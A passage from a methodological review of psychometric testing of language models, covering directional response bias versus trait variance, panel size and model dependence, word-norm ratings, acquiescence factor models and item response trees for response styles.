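Panels of models avoid these problems, but they are small. Meyer and colleagues had 56 models for 300 personality items. Those items form 44,850 pairs, while 56 answer sheets can vary in at most 55 independent directions, so standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis breaks down on the full set. Averaging the items by keying leaves one correlation per trait, which can be estimated from 56 models. For neuroticism it was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.80, which gives an interval of about 75 to 90% for the bias share. With ten models, the same correlation would widen that interval to 54 to 96%. Small panels also raise the error rate of significance tests. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests on panels of 11 to 20 models with a nominal error rate of 5% produce false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

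These intervals assume independent respondents. Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model family separately, reasoning that they are distinct trained systems. But related models resemble one another. *PhyloLM* (2024) describes a method that correctly recovered the family tree of five models in the Mistral family from their outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats any two models in the same fine-tuning tree as dependent, and its tests showed that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B is not independent of Llama 2-70B.

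Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters with the design effect,

$$1 + \rho_c(\bar n - 1),$$

where *n̄* is the average number of respondents per cluster and *ρ*<sub>c</sub> is the correlation between members of the same cluster. If the 56 models came from 14 families of four, and relatives correlated at 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the panel would be worth about 22 independent models. The formula is meant for averages, so applying it to a correlation is rough, but it would widen the interval for the neuroticism bias share to about 68 to 93%. Bias would still outweigh trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, took a different precaution with 25 models and 240 items, weighting repeated runs so that each model counted once and refitting the factors with one developer left out at a time.

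### One conversation or many

Factor models usually assume local independence, which means that once the latent variables are accounted for, one answer doesn't help predict another. Asking the questions in one conversation can violate this assumption, because the model reads its earlier answers before giving the next. If the model tends to repeat its last number, all its raw answers shift together, which resembles directional bias. If it stays consistent with how it has described itself, forward and reverse answers move apart, as they would with a trait. Lin regards this consistency as a property of the conversation, not as evidence of an underlying construct.

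How researchers group the items also matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared putting all 68 items in one call with making 12 calls, one per subscale. With a single call, carry-over between answers can spread across the whole questionnaire, whereas with separate calls it stays within each subscale and could be mistaken for 12 separate traits.

The size of the effect varies by model. In the persona data of Sühr and colleagues, Llama 2's average alpha was 0.94 when it could see its previous answers and 0.85 when it could not, but the difference was 0.02 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern whether they asked the items sequentially or in fresh conversations.

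### Ten models and 107,083 words

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 psycholinguistic norms, which are scales for qualities such as concreteness, humour, or how strongly people experience something through taste. Each model rated each word five times per norm at temperature 1, in a separate conversation each time. They used the repeats only to measure noise. This produced 74.9 million valid ratings, or about 5.4 million per norm.

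Because every model rated every word, they could fit a crossed random-effects model to each norm. With *i* for the model, *j* for the word and *k* for the repetition, it is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_j + \beta_i + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}.$$

The grand mean is μ. The consensus τ is how far a word's rating, averaged over models, lies from that mean. The offset β is how far a model's average over all words lies from it. The deviation ι is what remains of a model's typical rating of one word after subtracting the other three, and the noise ε is the scatter between its five attempts. "Random effects" means that the analysis treats words and models as draws from larger populations and estimates the variance of each term. Without repetitions, ι and ε would be inseparable. (Kriegmair and Wulff call τ "trait", but it is agreement between models about a word, not a characteristic of any one model.)

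Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and model-by-word deviations for 16.9% on average, which leaves about half for offsets and noise. The deviation share was lowest for valence (how positive a word is), at 4.8%. It averaged 14.3% over the five senses and reached 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association, where models rated words from very feminine to very masculine. Offsets were unusually large for morality.

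To check whether noise had produced the deviations, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings from the estimated consensus, offset and noise variances, with no deviation term, and refitted the full model. The spurious deviation share stayed below 0.033% in 100 simulations per norm, so noise does not explain the deviations. But the simulated models all used the scale equally widely, so the simulations don't test whether differences in scale use could have produced the deviations.

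The result is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that models differ mainly in bias. In their equation, the trait is whatever a model shows consistently across all the items of a scale. A stable reaction to a single item counts as noise, and with one answer per item they could not have separated it from randomness. A model may therefore have many stable reactions to individual words or statements that don't form a trait.

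### What the offset contains

The offset corresponds to directional bias only if models agree, on average, about the words. Without reversed scales, we can't tell whether a model with higher morality ratings than another judges more words morally relevant or just favours high numbers. Morality is the only norm with a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so a high offset on the others can't be acquiescence in the strict sense. The arousal scale ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, so a model that favours high numbers would look calm.

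Valence is a partial exception. Models rated how positive and how negative each word was on separate scales from 0 to 3, and Kriegmair and Wulff subtracted the negative rating from the positive one. This cancels any constant shift toward high numbers, so a valence offset is better evidence of a real difference in judgement. For the other norms, one could compare a model's offsets across scales. If its ratings were shifted toward high numbers on all of them, including the arousal scale, where high numbers mean calm, the cause would probably be response style.

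The estimate of the offset variance is imprecise despite the millions of ratings, because it comes from only ten models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from gpt-oss. Even if all ten were independent and their offsets normally distributed, a 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

### Stretching the scale

A deviation may also reflect how a model uses the scale rather than its opinion of a word. Suppose two models rate two words for humour on a scale from 1 to 7. Both rate the second word as much funnier, but model A rarely uses the ends of the scale, while model B uses them often.

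| | Model A | Model B | Consensus average | A's deviation | B's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Word 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | −1 | +1 |

Both models average 4, so neither has an offset. Even with no noise across repetitions, the decomposition assigns 20% of the variation to model-by-word deviations, although the models rank the words identically and differ only in how extreme their answers are.

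In general, if model *i* multiplies the consensus τ<sub>j</sub> for word *j* by a factor *s*<sub>i</sub> that averages 1 across models, its deviation for that word is (*s*<sub>i</sub> − 1)τ<sub>j</sub>. The variance of the deviations is then var(*s*) × var(τ). Models A and B have factors of 0.5 and 1.5. When the words' average is not at the middle of the scale, as is presumably the case for taste, stretching around the middle also changes a model's offset.

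As a rough estimate, stretching could account for the whole 4.8% for valence if *s* had a standard deviation of about 0.22, even if consensus made up the rest of the variance. For gender association, the standard deviation would have to be at least 0.72, so that some models used a quarter of the average spread and others nearly twice the average. Models are unlikely to differ that much in ordinary extreme responding. But a single model that read the scale backwards would be enough. With nine factors of +1 and one of −1, the deviations would have 56% as much variance as the consensus, slightly more than gender association requires. Such a misreading could also inflate the deviations for arousal, whose scale runs in an unusual direction.

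A second test by Kriegmair and Wulff provides some evidence against stretching. For each model, they predicted its deviations on one norm from its deviations on the other 13, using ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to avoid overfitting. They then predicted the same deviations from those of each of the other models, and divided the first *R*² by the average of the others. The mean ratio ranged from 1.74 to 3.43 across models, compared with 1.16 to 1.49 for the raw ratings.

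If deviations came only from uniform stretching, every model's deviations on a norm would be the same consensus values multiplied by a constant. A regression absorbs constants, so another model's deviations would predict as well as the model's own, and the ratio would be about 1. The ratio would also be about 1 if a model read the scale backwards. The observed ratios therefore suggest that models differ in more than how far they stretch the scale.

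Stretching could still raise the ratio indirectly. If a model stretches by an average amount, its deviations are mostly noise and predict little about any other model's, which lowers the denominator. Response styles can also be nonlinear. A model that avoids the middle category or rounds to the ends distorts every norm in its own way, so its deviations on different norms would resemble one another more than they resemble other models' deviations. The ratio also doesn't show how large the *R*² values are, since 0.60 and 0.20 give a ratio of 3, as do 0.03 and 0.01.

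A more direct test would give each model its own stretching factor and measure how much of the 16.9% remained. Researchers who study trained tasters already do this, because tasters also differ in how much of the scale they use. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* introduces the Mixed Assessor Model, which adds each product's average score as a predictor with a separate slope for every taster. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits that slope into a taster's general habit of spreading scores and their sensitivity to one quality, such as sweetness. For language models, the general part would be a response style, while the specific part could be a real difference in how strongly a model distinguishes words on one norm.

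## Does the acquiescence factor fit language model answers?

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues looked for directional bias in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A simple score computed from the models' answers showed all three leaning toward agreement. They also tried to fit a factor model that included acquiescence, but it did not reach a solution, possibly because of how they specified it.

### Agree bias in three models

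The models first answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas. Sühr and colleagues recoded the reverse-keyed answers, averaged the two kinds of item separately, and called the difference between the averages a model's agree bias. On a five-point scale, recoding turns the average raw answer to reverse-keyed items, *R̄*<sub>r</sub>, into 6 − *R̄*<sub>r</sub>. The agree bias is therefore

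$$a = \bar R_f - (6 - \bar R_r) = \bar R_f + \bar R_r - 6 = 2\hat b,$$

which is exactly twice the half-sum estimate of bias. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. These scores correspond to an upward shift of 0.3 points per answer for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two.

A positive score could mean that the statements were easy to agree with. Sühr and colleagues therefore compared the models with 1,015,342 people who had answered the same items online. These people's average agree bias was close to zero, and scores as high as those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were rare among them (*p* < 0.005). GPT-4's score was higher than those of 89% of people, which is high but not statistically significant. Because the score pools all five traits, a respondent's trait levels can affect it if some traits have more reversed items than others, but this is unlikely to account for a score of 1.5.

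### A factor model without a solution

For the factor analysis, each model played 100 personas and answered the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire in which half the items are reverse-keyed. Each trait has 12 items, four for each of three facets. The facets of extraversion, for example, are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. One measure of fit was the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a factor model that does no better than treating all items as unrelated. Sühr and colleagues counted 0.95 or more as acceptable. The table gives averages over the five traits for runs in which the models could see their previous answers.

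| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | Three facets plus acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | no solution |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | no solution |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | no solution |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | acceptable or nearly so |

The model in the last column did not converge on any language model's answers, whether or not each item had its own conversation. By contrast, *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* (Føllesdal and Soto, 2022) successfully fitted an exploratory factor model with a random intercept to the answers of 409 people, and the results supported the questionnaire's intended structure.

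But Sühr and colleagues used a different acquiescence model for the language models' answers from the one that fits human answers, which fixes the acquiescence loadings at 1 and lets the three facets correlate. The code in their appendix leaves those loadings free, apart from any constraint the software adds to set the factor's scale, and fixes the correlations between facets at zero.

These changes alter what the extra factor means. The facets of extraversion correlate in people, at 0.46 to 0.54 in one of Føllesdal and Soto's samples. If the model fixes those correlations at zero, the extra factor has to account for them. With free loadings, it can do so by loading positively on forward-keyed items and negatively on reverse-keyed ones. It then represents extraversion, not acquiescence. Sühr and colleagues never fitted the strict random intercept, so the failure here is not evidence against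 it.

The forced zeros must also be why GPT-4's index in the table falls from 0.78 to 0.55. A model with three correlated facets should fit about as well as the one-factor model or better, because it contains that model as the special case in which the facets correlate perfectly. The figure of 0.90 for people comes from a model with correlated facets, so it is not a fair benchmark for the other numbers in its column.

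Even the strict version might have failed on these data. If GPT-4 raised every character's answers equally, the factor would have no variance to estimate, which can prevent convergence. A hundred questionnaires per model is also a small sample for this kind of analysis.

A principal component analysis, which extracts the main dimensions of variation without a prior model, is easier to interpret. Items keyed in opposite directions should load with opposite signs. Sühr and colleagues found limited separation of this kind in GPT-4 and none in the other two models. In another experiment, they dropped the personas and fixed the first answer at one of the five scale points, so that the remaining 59 answers could follow it. The two kinds of item then separated even less in GPT-4's answers. Either acquiescence that varies between questionnaires or misreading the reverse-keyed items would produce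 this pattern.

### Five traits and 56 models

Meyer and colleagues avoided the convergence problem by correlating respondents' average answers to forward-keyed items with their average answers to reverse-keyed items. A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. The respondents were 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models. For personality, they used the IPIP-NEO-300, which has 60 items per trait, 40 to 60% of them reverse-keyed.

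| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, constant responders removed | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

On every trait, the correlation is positive for models and negative for people. These correlations give bias shares of 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for the people. The contrast holds despite the uncertainty from having only 56 models, since even the lowest confidence limit for any trait, +0.42 for agreeableness, would give a bias share of 71%.

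Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Such a model has the same average on both kinds of item, so it lies exactly on the line that pure bias would produce, and a few such points can raise a correlation considerably. Without these five models, the bias shares are about 78 to 87%. Most of the five were small, but one had 30 billion parameters.

Meyer and colleagues may have added to the bias by restricting the open-weight models' output to the valid options, so a model could not decline an item such as "I like to go to parties". In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) let nine models leave items unanswered. Even after retries, the models gave no valid answer to 13% of items overall and about a quarter of those on extraversion and emotional stability. If a model treats an item as inapplicable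 but has to give a number, it may fall back on a default. Messick described a similar kind of acquiescence in people, who tend to agree with items they don't know how to answer.

### Larger and proprietary models

Half-sums give a bias estimate for each model, so Meyer and colleagues could test whether more capable models are less biased. Among the open-weight models, the size of the bias, ignoring its direction, correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at −0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait, but none of these correlations was significant. With 46 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to +0.04, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly substantial decline in bias as models get larger.

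The proprietary models provide somewhat better evidence that bias decreases with capability. They were less biased than the open-weight models, and the difference was significant for agreeableness (*p* = 0.007) and neuroticism (*p* = 0.028), though only the agreeableness result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five traits. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice it on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues queried these models, which included three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, in April and May 2026.

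Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average human respondent, on the grounds that averaging removes noise, and found the models consistently more biased. This comparison is less fair than the one with the human median. Averaging thousands of people also makes those who favor high numbers offset those who favor low ones, so only a lean that most people share remains. Each model was compared individually, with its own leaning intact.

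### Reversed items and internal consistency

To test whether the same thing happens outside personality questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments on risk taking, including self-report scales and choices between gambles. In a gamble, a directional bias is a preference for an option's label or position. If the risky option is B in some problems and A in others, someone who likes risk will switch between B and A, while someone who always picks B will look risk-seeking in the first set and cautious in the second.

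Across all 29 instruments, they compared the proportion of reversed items, *p*, with the average correlation between recoded items, *r̄*. The random-intercept model predicts how the two should be related. On a long scale, pairs of items keyed in the same direction outnumber mixed pairs by a fraction (1 − 2*p*)² of all pairs. Bias raises the recoded correlation in the matched pairs and lowers it in the mixed ones, so if each item has a variance of 1,

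$$\bar r \approx \mathrm{var}(\theta) + (1-2p)^2\,\mathrm{var}(b).$$

*r̄* is the sum of the trait and bias variances when no items are reversed, and the trait variance alone when half are. For the language models, *r̄* averaged 0.61 on instruments with few or no reversed items, where Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, *r̄* was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the gambling tasks. By this formula, nearly all of the 0.61 was bias variance.

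Among the language models, the correlation between *p* and *r̄* was −0.95, so the proportion of reversed items accounted for about 90% of the variance in consistency between instruments. Subject matter and length could explain little beyond that. In people the correlation was −0.41, so the proportion of reversed items accounted for only 17% of the variance. Some decline in consistency as that proportion rises is expected in people too, because they have a little directional bias and reversed items are often slightly poorer measures.

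Meyer and colleagues tested this relationship under ten conditions, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all of them. They varied whether the prompt included the model's earlier answers, whether they read its answer from the generated text or from the probabilities it assigned to each option, and whether the scale ran from low to high or the reverse. In some conditions the model continued the answer histories of 1,507 real participants. Models above and below 7.5 billion parameters gave nearly the same correlations. Negation does not explain the relationship either. For instance, only one of the 30 items on the Barratt scale of impulsiveness contains an explicit negation.

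None of these checks rules out the possibility that models misread reversed items, which would make balanced scales look inconsistent just as a bias would. In one of the gambling tasks, the reversal of labels also coincides with a switch from gains to losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern could choose the same label throughout, and the analysis would count a real preference about risk as bias.

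### Two profiles from one questionnaire

A shift that cancels out of a balanced score still affects a score based on only the forward-keyed or only the reverse-keyed items. With the upward bias of 0.75 that Sühr and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, the two halves would give trait scores 1.5 points apart on a scale that spans four points.

Meyer and colleagues made this comparison with 14 instruments that contain both kinds of item. On their standardized measure, the average bias ranged from 0.15 in the most stable model to 0.99 in the least stable, with a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. The value for people was 0.09, but this again describes the average person and so understates how much a typical individual's two profiles would differ.

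The instability was greater on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that this is because training data contain more about personality tests, including which answers go together. If so, some of the apparent coherence on the Big Five reflects the models' familiarity with the questionnaire. The headline bias shares are based on the personality results, so they come from the domain in which the models were more stable.

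### Agreement, high numbers or the word "No"

Sühr and colleagues found that all three models they tested leaned toward agreement, and suggested that the cause might be training on human feedback, if raters prefer responses that agree with them. In the larger panel, however, some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones. Meyer and colleagues argue that sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with users, would have pushed the models in the same direction. "Acquiescence factor" is therefore a misleading name for what they measured, and "directional bias" is more accurate.

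It is still unclear whether a model favors one end of the scale because of its number, its label or its position in the list. Reversing the whole scale cannot settle this, since any of these would still shift all the answers together. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale for only half of the items, but have not yet tried it. This would expose a tendency to choose high numbers, because a high number would mean agreement on half of the items and disagreement on the other half. But a tendency to choose the word "agree" would follow the label and remain mixed up with the trait unless the statements were reversed as well.

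Braun (2025) tested for acquiescence with yes-or-no questions in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, and concluded that models tend to answer "no" in English whether that signals agreement or disagreement. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as whether a clause is valid or void. Other versions asked whether the model agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. In the English data, all five models answered "no" to the "agree" version 29 to 187% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version.

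The "disagree" version is the real test, because "no" there means that the clause is valid. A model that answered purely from content should therefore say "no" as often as it had chosen "valid". Braun again compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second option, "void", and found an increase for four of the five models. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen "valid" 2,915 times and "void" 479 times, and it answered "no" 1,390 times. That is a large increase over 479 but less than half of the 2,915 that consistent answers would require.

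Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions with each other avoids the neutral baseline. A model that answers from content should answer "no" to exactly one version of each of the 3,394 English questions, for a total of 3,394 "no" answers. A larger total indicates a lean toward "no", and a smaller total a lean toward "yes". The last column below is half the difference from 3,394, as a percentage of the questions.

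| Model | "No" when asked if it agrees | "No" when asked if it disagrees | Total | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 | 13 points toward "yes" |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 | 10 points toward "yes" |
| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 | 14 points toward "yes" |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 | 15 points toward "yes" |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 | 1 point toward "no" |

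By this calculation, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans, which contradicts Braun's conclusion. All five models lean toward "yes" in Polish, and the results in German are mixed. For comparison, Braun cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect of acquiescence in human surveys.

Braun's counts do show that models accepted the proposition less often in both reworded versions than in the neutral one. The neutral version may explain this difference, since it always listed first the option that later became "yes". A model that prefers the first option would have chosen it too often there, so the other versions would seem to make the model more negative. Some of the lean toward "yes" may also come from misreading. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to 33% of the "agree" questions and 41% of the "disagree" questions, as if it barely distinguished between them.

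*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same logic to 16 models' judgments about when to act. It separates a model's apparent caution into a threshold that depends on the evidence and a bias toward the word "No". When the question was reversed, seven models remained cautious under all three new wordings. Four others, three of them from the Qwen3.5 family, switched direction under all three, so their caution had been a preference for an answer word. These results and the two-sided bias in the larger panel make it doubtful that language models share a general tendency to agree or to refuse.

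### Estimated, but hardly tested

A bias share of 81 to 90% describes how variance divides if the random-intercept model is correct, but it doesn't test that assumption. Any correlation between −1 and +1 gives a share between 0 and 100%, so the calculation would return a plausible number even if an entirely different process had produced the data. Meyer and colleagues report no fit indices. They do add a supplementary test based on the slope relating recoded scores to raw ones, and the close match between reversed items and consistency is a prediction that could have failed. But a language model that misreads reversals also passes that test.

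The existing answers allow a stricter test. Each language model has ten averages on the IPIP-NEO-300, one for each keying of each trait, and these supply 55 variances and covariances. A factor model with five correlated traits, a single bias common to all the averages, and separate noise for each needs 26 parameters. That leaves 29 degrees of freedom for testing it. For example, the bias would have to shift the neuroticism items by the same amount as the openness items. Billiet and McClendon asked for this kind of evidence in people when they required the factor to affect answers about separate concepts. With fifty-six language models, the fit indices would be imprecise, but they should still detect a badly wrong factor model.

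The evidence on stability partly meets that requirement. Meyer and colleagues report that the direction and size of a model's bias stay fairly consistent within an inventory and among instruments of the same type, but less so between self-report scales and behavioral tasks. The tendency to choose high numbers and the tendency to choose option B may be separate, in which case a single bias term per model is too simple. An analyst could not then measure a model's bias on a rating scale and use it to correct the same model's choices between gambles.

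### When every model has the same trait

Models' answers can reflect a trait even when the bias share is high. The share compares the variance in bias with the variance in the trait, so it rises if bias varies more or the trait varies less. Developers train most assistants to be helpful, calm and considerate. If that training worked equally well on every model, all of them would be highly agreeable, the trait would barely vary, and even slight differences in bias would account for most of the remaining variance.

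The table shows three invented groups with the same spread of bias. The trait spread for people is realistic, since Føllesdal and Soto found standard deviations of 0.51 to 0.86 for the Big Five.

| | People | Models with a shared trait | Models that ignore content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait level | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of trait | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of bias | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
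| Bias share | 11% | 86% | 86% |
| Average answer, forward-keyed items | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Average answer, reverse-keyed items (not recoded) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The two groups of models have the same bias share but answer very differently. Models in the middle column consistently agree with agreeable statements and disagree with disagreeable ones, while those in the last column treat both kinds alike. The bias is also no larger than in people. Under these conditions, the questionnaire mostly ranks models by bias, but that does not make a given model's agreeableness an artifact.

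Trained models do appear to resemble one another. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. When they compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the training appeared to move scores toward socially desirable traits. Shao and colleagues also found a common profile in their nine models, with agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability above the midpoint and dominance and sadistic impulse below it.

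Shao and colleagues also found differences between models on 19 of 20 dimensions, and runs of the same model resembled each other more than they resembled runs of other models. This counts against the idea that all assistants have the same profile, but a stable directional bias would repeat across runs just as a stable trait would. The word ratings by Kriegmair and Wulff are stronger evidence of real differences, because removing each model's overall offset leaves its reactions to particular words. A Big Five questionnaire may show little trait variance partly because psychologists designed it around the ways people differ.

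The average trait level can distinguish the two groups of models in the table. The results from Meyer and colleagues count against the objection, because their models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits. If training had given the models a common desirable character, they should have clustered well above the midpoint on agreeableness and well below it on neuroticism. Many of the open-weight models were also more biased than people in absolute terms, which low trait variance cannot explain. For most of the panel, the high bias share seems to reflect answers that depend only weakly on the items' content.

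The objection is more persuasive for the proprietary models. Their bias was no larger than the human median on two of the five traits, and their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open-weight models. Assistants with similar trained characters and a roughly human amount of bias would likely produce both findings. Ten models are too few to establish this, but reporting their average trait levels and the two variances separately would be more informative than reporting another bias share.

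## Item response trees: separating midpoint, direction and extremity

A directional bias moves all of a respondent's answers the same way. Two language models without this bias can still use the scale very differently, one giving mostly 1s and 5s and the other mostly 2s, 3s and 4s. An acquiescence factor can't represent that difference, but an item response tree can, because it treats each rating as the result of several yes-or-no decisions and gives each decision its own latent variable. Böckenholt (2012) described such trees, and *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) showed that they can be estimated with ordinary software for mixed-effects regression.

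### Three decisions in one rating

In the usual tree for a five-point item, the first decision is whether to take the midpoint. A respondent who doesn't take it decides whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to choose the end point or the moderate answer. Each decision is a node of the tree, and a yes-or-no variable called a pseudo-item records its outcome. If *m*, *a* and *e* are the probabilities of "yes" at the three nodes, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The last column of the table uses *m* = 0.2, *a* = 0.7 and *e* = 0.1.

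| Answer | Midpoint? | Agree? | Extreme? | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)*e* | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*) | 0.216 |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | *m* | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1 − *m*)*a*(1 − *e*) | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1 − *m*)*ae* | 0.056 |

A dash marks a node the respondent never reached, and the software treats it as missing. Someone who answers 3 therefore provides no information about direction or extremity.

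The simplest version uses a Rasch model at each node. The probability of "yes" then depends on the difference between the respondent's level of a latent variable and the difficulty of that decision for that item. For respondent *i* and item *j*,

$$m_{ij} = F(\gamma_i - \beta_{1j}), \qquad a_{ij} = F(\theta_i - \beta_{2j}), \qquad e_{ij} = F(\eta_i - \beta_{3j}), \qquad F(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}.$$

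Here γ is the tendency toward midpoint responding, θ is the trait, η is the tendency toward extreme responding, and the βs are the difficulties. If all three difficulties are zero, the respondent in the example has γ = −1.39, θ = 0.85 and η = −2.20.

The nodes follow a logical order that need not match any order in time. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) point out in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* that agreeing and agreeing strongly don't imply a sequence of steps, so a tree can equally well start with agreement. What a node measures depends on the decisions the analyst places above it.

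The agreement node still mixes directional bias with the trait. With reverse-keyed items, an analyst can separate the two by replacing θ at this node with *kθ* + *b*, where *k* is the keying and *b* is the directional bias, as in the acquiescence model. The extra branch that Plieninger and Heck added is another way to separate them. This separation is essential for language models because Meyer and colleagues traced so much of the variation to directional bias.

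### Strong traits also lead to end points

The basic tree assumes that the midpoint and extremity nodes reflect only response style. This is implausible, because someone who worries constantly will choose "strongly agree" over "agree" more often than someone who worries a little, even without a preference for end points.

The partial credit model, a standard model for ratings in which only the trait matters, shows how large the effect can be. It gives the log-odds of each answer *r* against the one just below it as

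$$\log\frac{P(r)}{P(r-1)} = \theta - \delta_r.$$

Take an item with thresholds δ of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and sort its answers by the nodes of the tree.

| | Trait level 0 | Trait level 1 | Trait level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the midpoint | 40% | 26% | 8% |
| Agrees, if not at the midpoint | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| Goes to the end point, if agreeing | 18% | 38% | 62% |
| Goes to the end point, if disagreeing | 18% | 8% | 3% |

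None of these respondents has a response style. Yet when they agree, the one at level 2 chooses the end point more than three times as often as the one at level 0, and the basic tree can account for this only by giving the level 2 respondent a higher η. *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* (Merhof, Böhm and Meiser, 2023) calls this a mimicry effect, because the style factor captures some of the variation that the trait causes.

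On the disagreeing side, a stronger trait makes end points rarer, so the two sides partly offset each other when respondents agree and disagree about equally often. Merhof and colleagues therefore expected the effect to be worst when most answers fall on one side of the scale. The trait and the style should correlate positively if most answers are at the high end and negatively if most are at the low end. To test this, they generated answers to four-point items from a partial credit model without any response style, moved the average trait level up to one standard deviation above the items, and fitted the basic tree. The estimates became more biased as the answers became more lopsided.

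Merhof (2024), in *Improving the Measurement and Understanding of Response Process Heterogeneity by IRTree Modeling*, also summarizes a case with real survey data. The basic tree estimated the variance of the extreme style at 5.74 and its correlation with the trait at 0.41, while another analysis suggested that the true figures were 4.02 and 0.19. A researcher who relied on the basic tree might have concluded that people high on the trait tend to choose end points.

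Merhof concludes that mimicry requires lopsided answers, but the table suggests that this needs qualifying. By symmetry, a respondent at −2 would also choose the end point in about 62% of non-midpoint answers, so people far from the middle in either direction appear to have an extreme response style. Balanced answers should remove the false correlation between style and trait, but perhaps not all of the false variance in style.

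The damage to trait scores is much smaller. In Merhof's simulations, even misspecified trees recovered the rank order of respondents on the trait very well. *Using IRTree Models to Promote Selection Validity in the Presence of Extreme Response Styles* similarly reports that ignoring extreme responding when it was present led to poor selection decisions, while fitting a tree when it was absent did very little harm. The basic tree may therefore be adequate for correcting trait scores, but its η is not a reliable measure of how strong a model's extreme style is.

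### Putting the trait back into the outer nodes

Meiser, Plieninger and Henninger proposed a repair in 2019, which is to let the trait influence the choice of end points as well. In the form that Merhof uses, the two extremity nodes become

$$P(\text{extreme}\mid\text{agree}) = F(\eta_i + \alpha\theta_i - \beta_{3j}), \qquad P(\text{extreme}\mid\text{disagree}) = F(\eta_i - \alpha\theta_i - \beta_{4j}).$$

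The style raises the chance of an end point on both sides of the scale, while the trait raises it on one side and lowers it on the other. The loading α measures how strongly the trait acts at the outer nodes compared with the agreement node, where its loading is 1. If the outer nodes measured only style, α would be zero.

Meiser and colleagues estimated such loadings from 477 people's answers to eight six-point items about how well they monitor their own thinking. Their tree first separates agreement from disagreement. On each side, it then separates the mildest answer from the two stronger ones, and finally separates those two from each other. The items form two subscales, so the model has two traits.

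| Average loading of the trait | Online monitoring | Metacognitive awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 2.96 | 2.55 |
| Mildest answer or not | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| End point or not | 1.32 | 1.38 |

The trait still had a substantial influence at the extremity nodes, about half its influence on agreement. Meiser and colleagues warn against reading too much into the decline in the trait's influence from the top of the tree to the bottom, since peculiarities of single items can produce a similar pattern. Mimicry should be worst when people mostly rate themselves highly, as they did in this sample, but the correlations between traits and styles stayed small.

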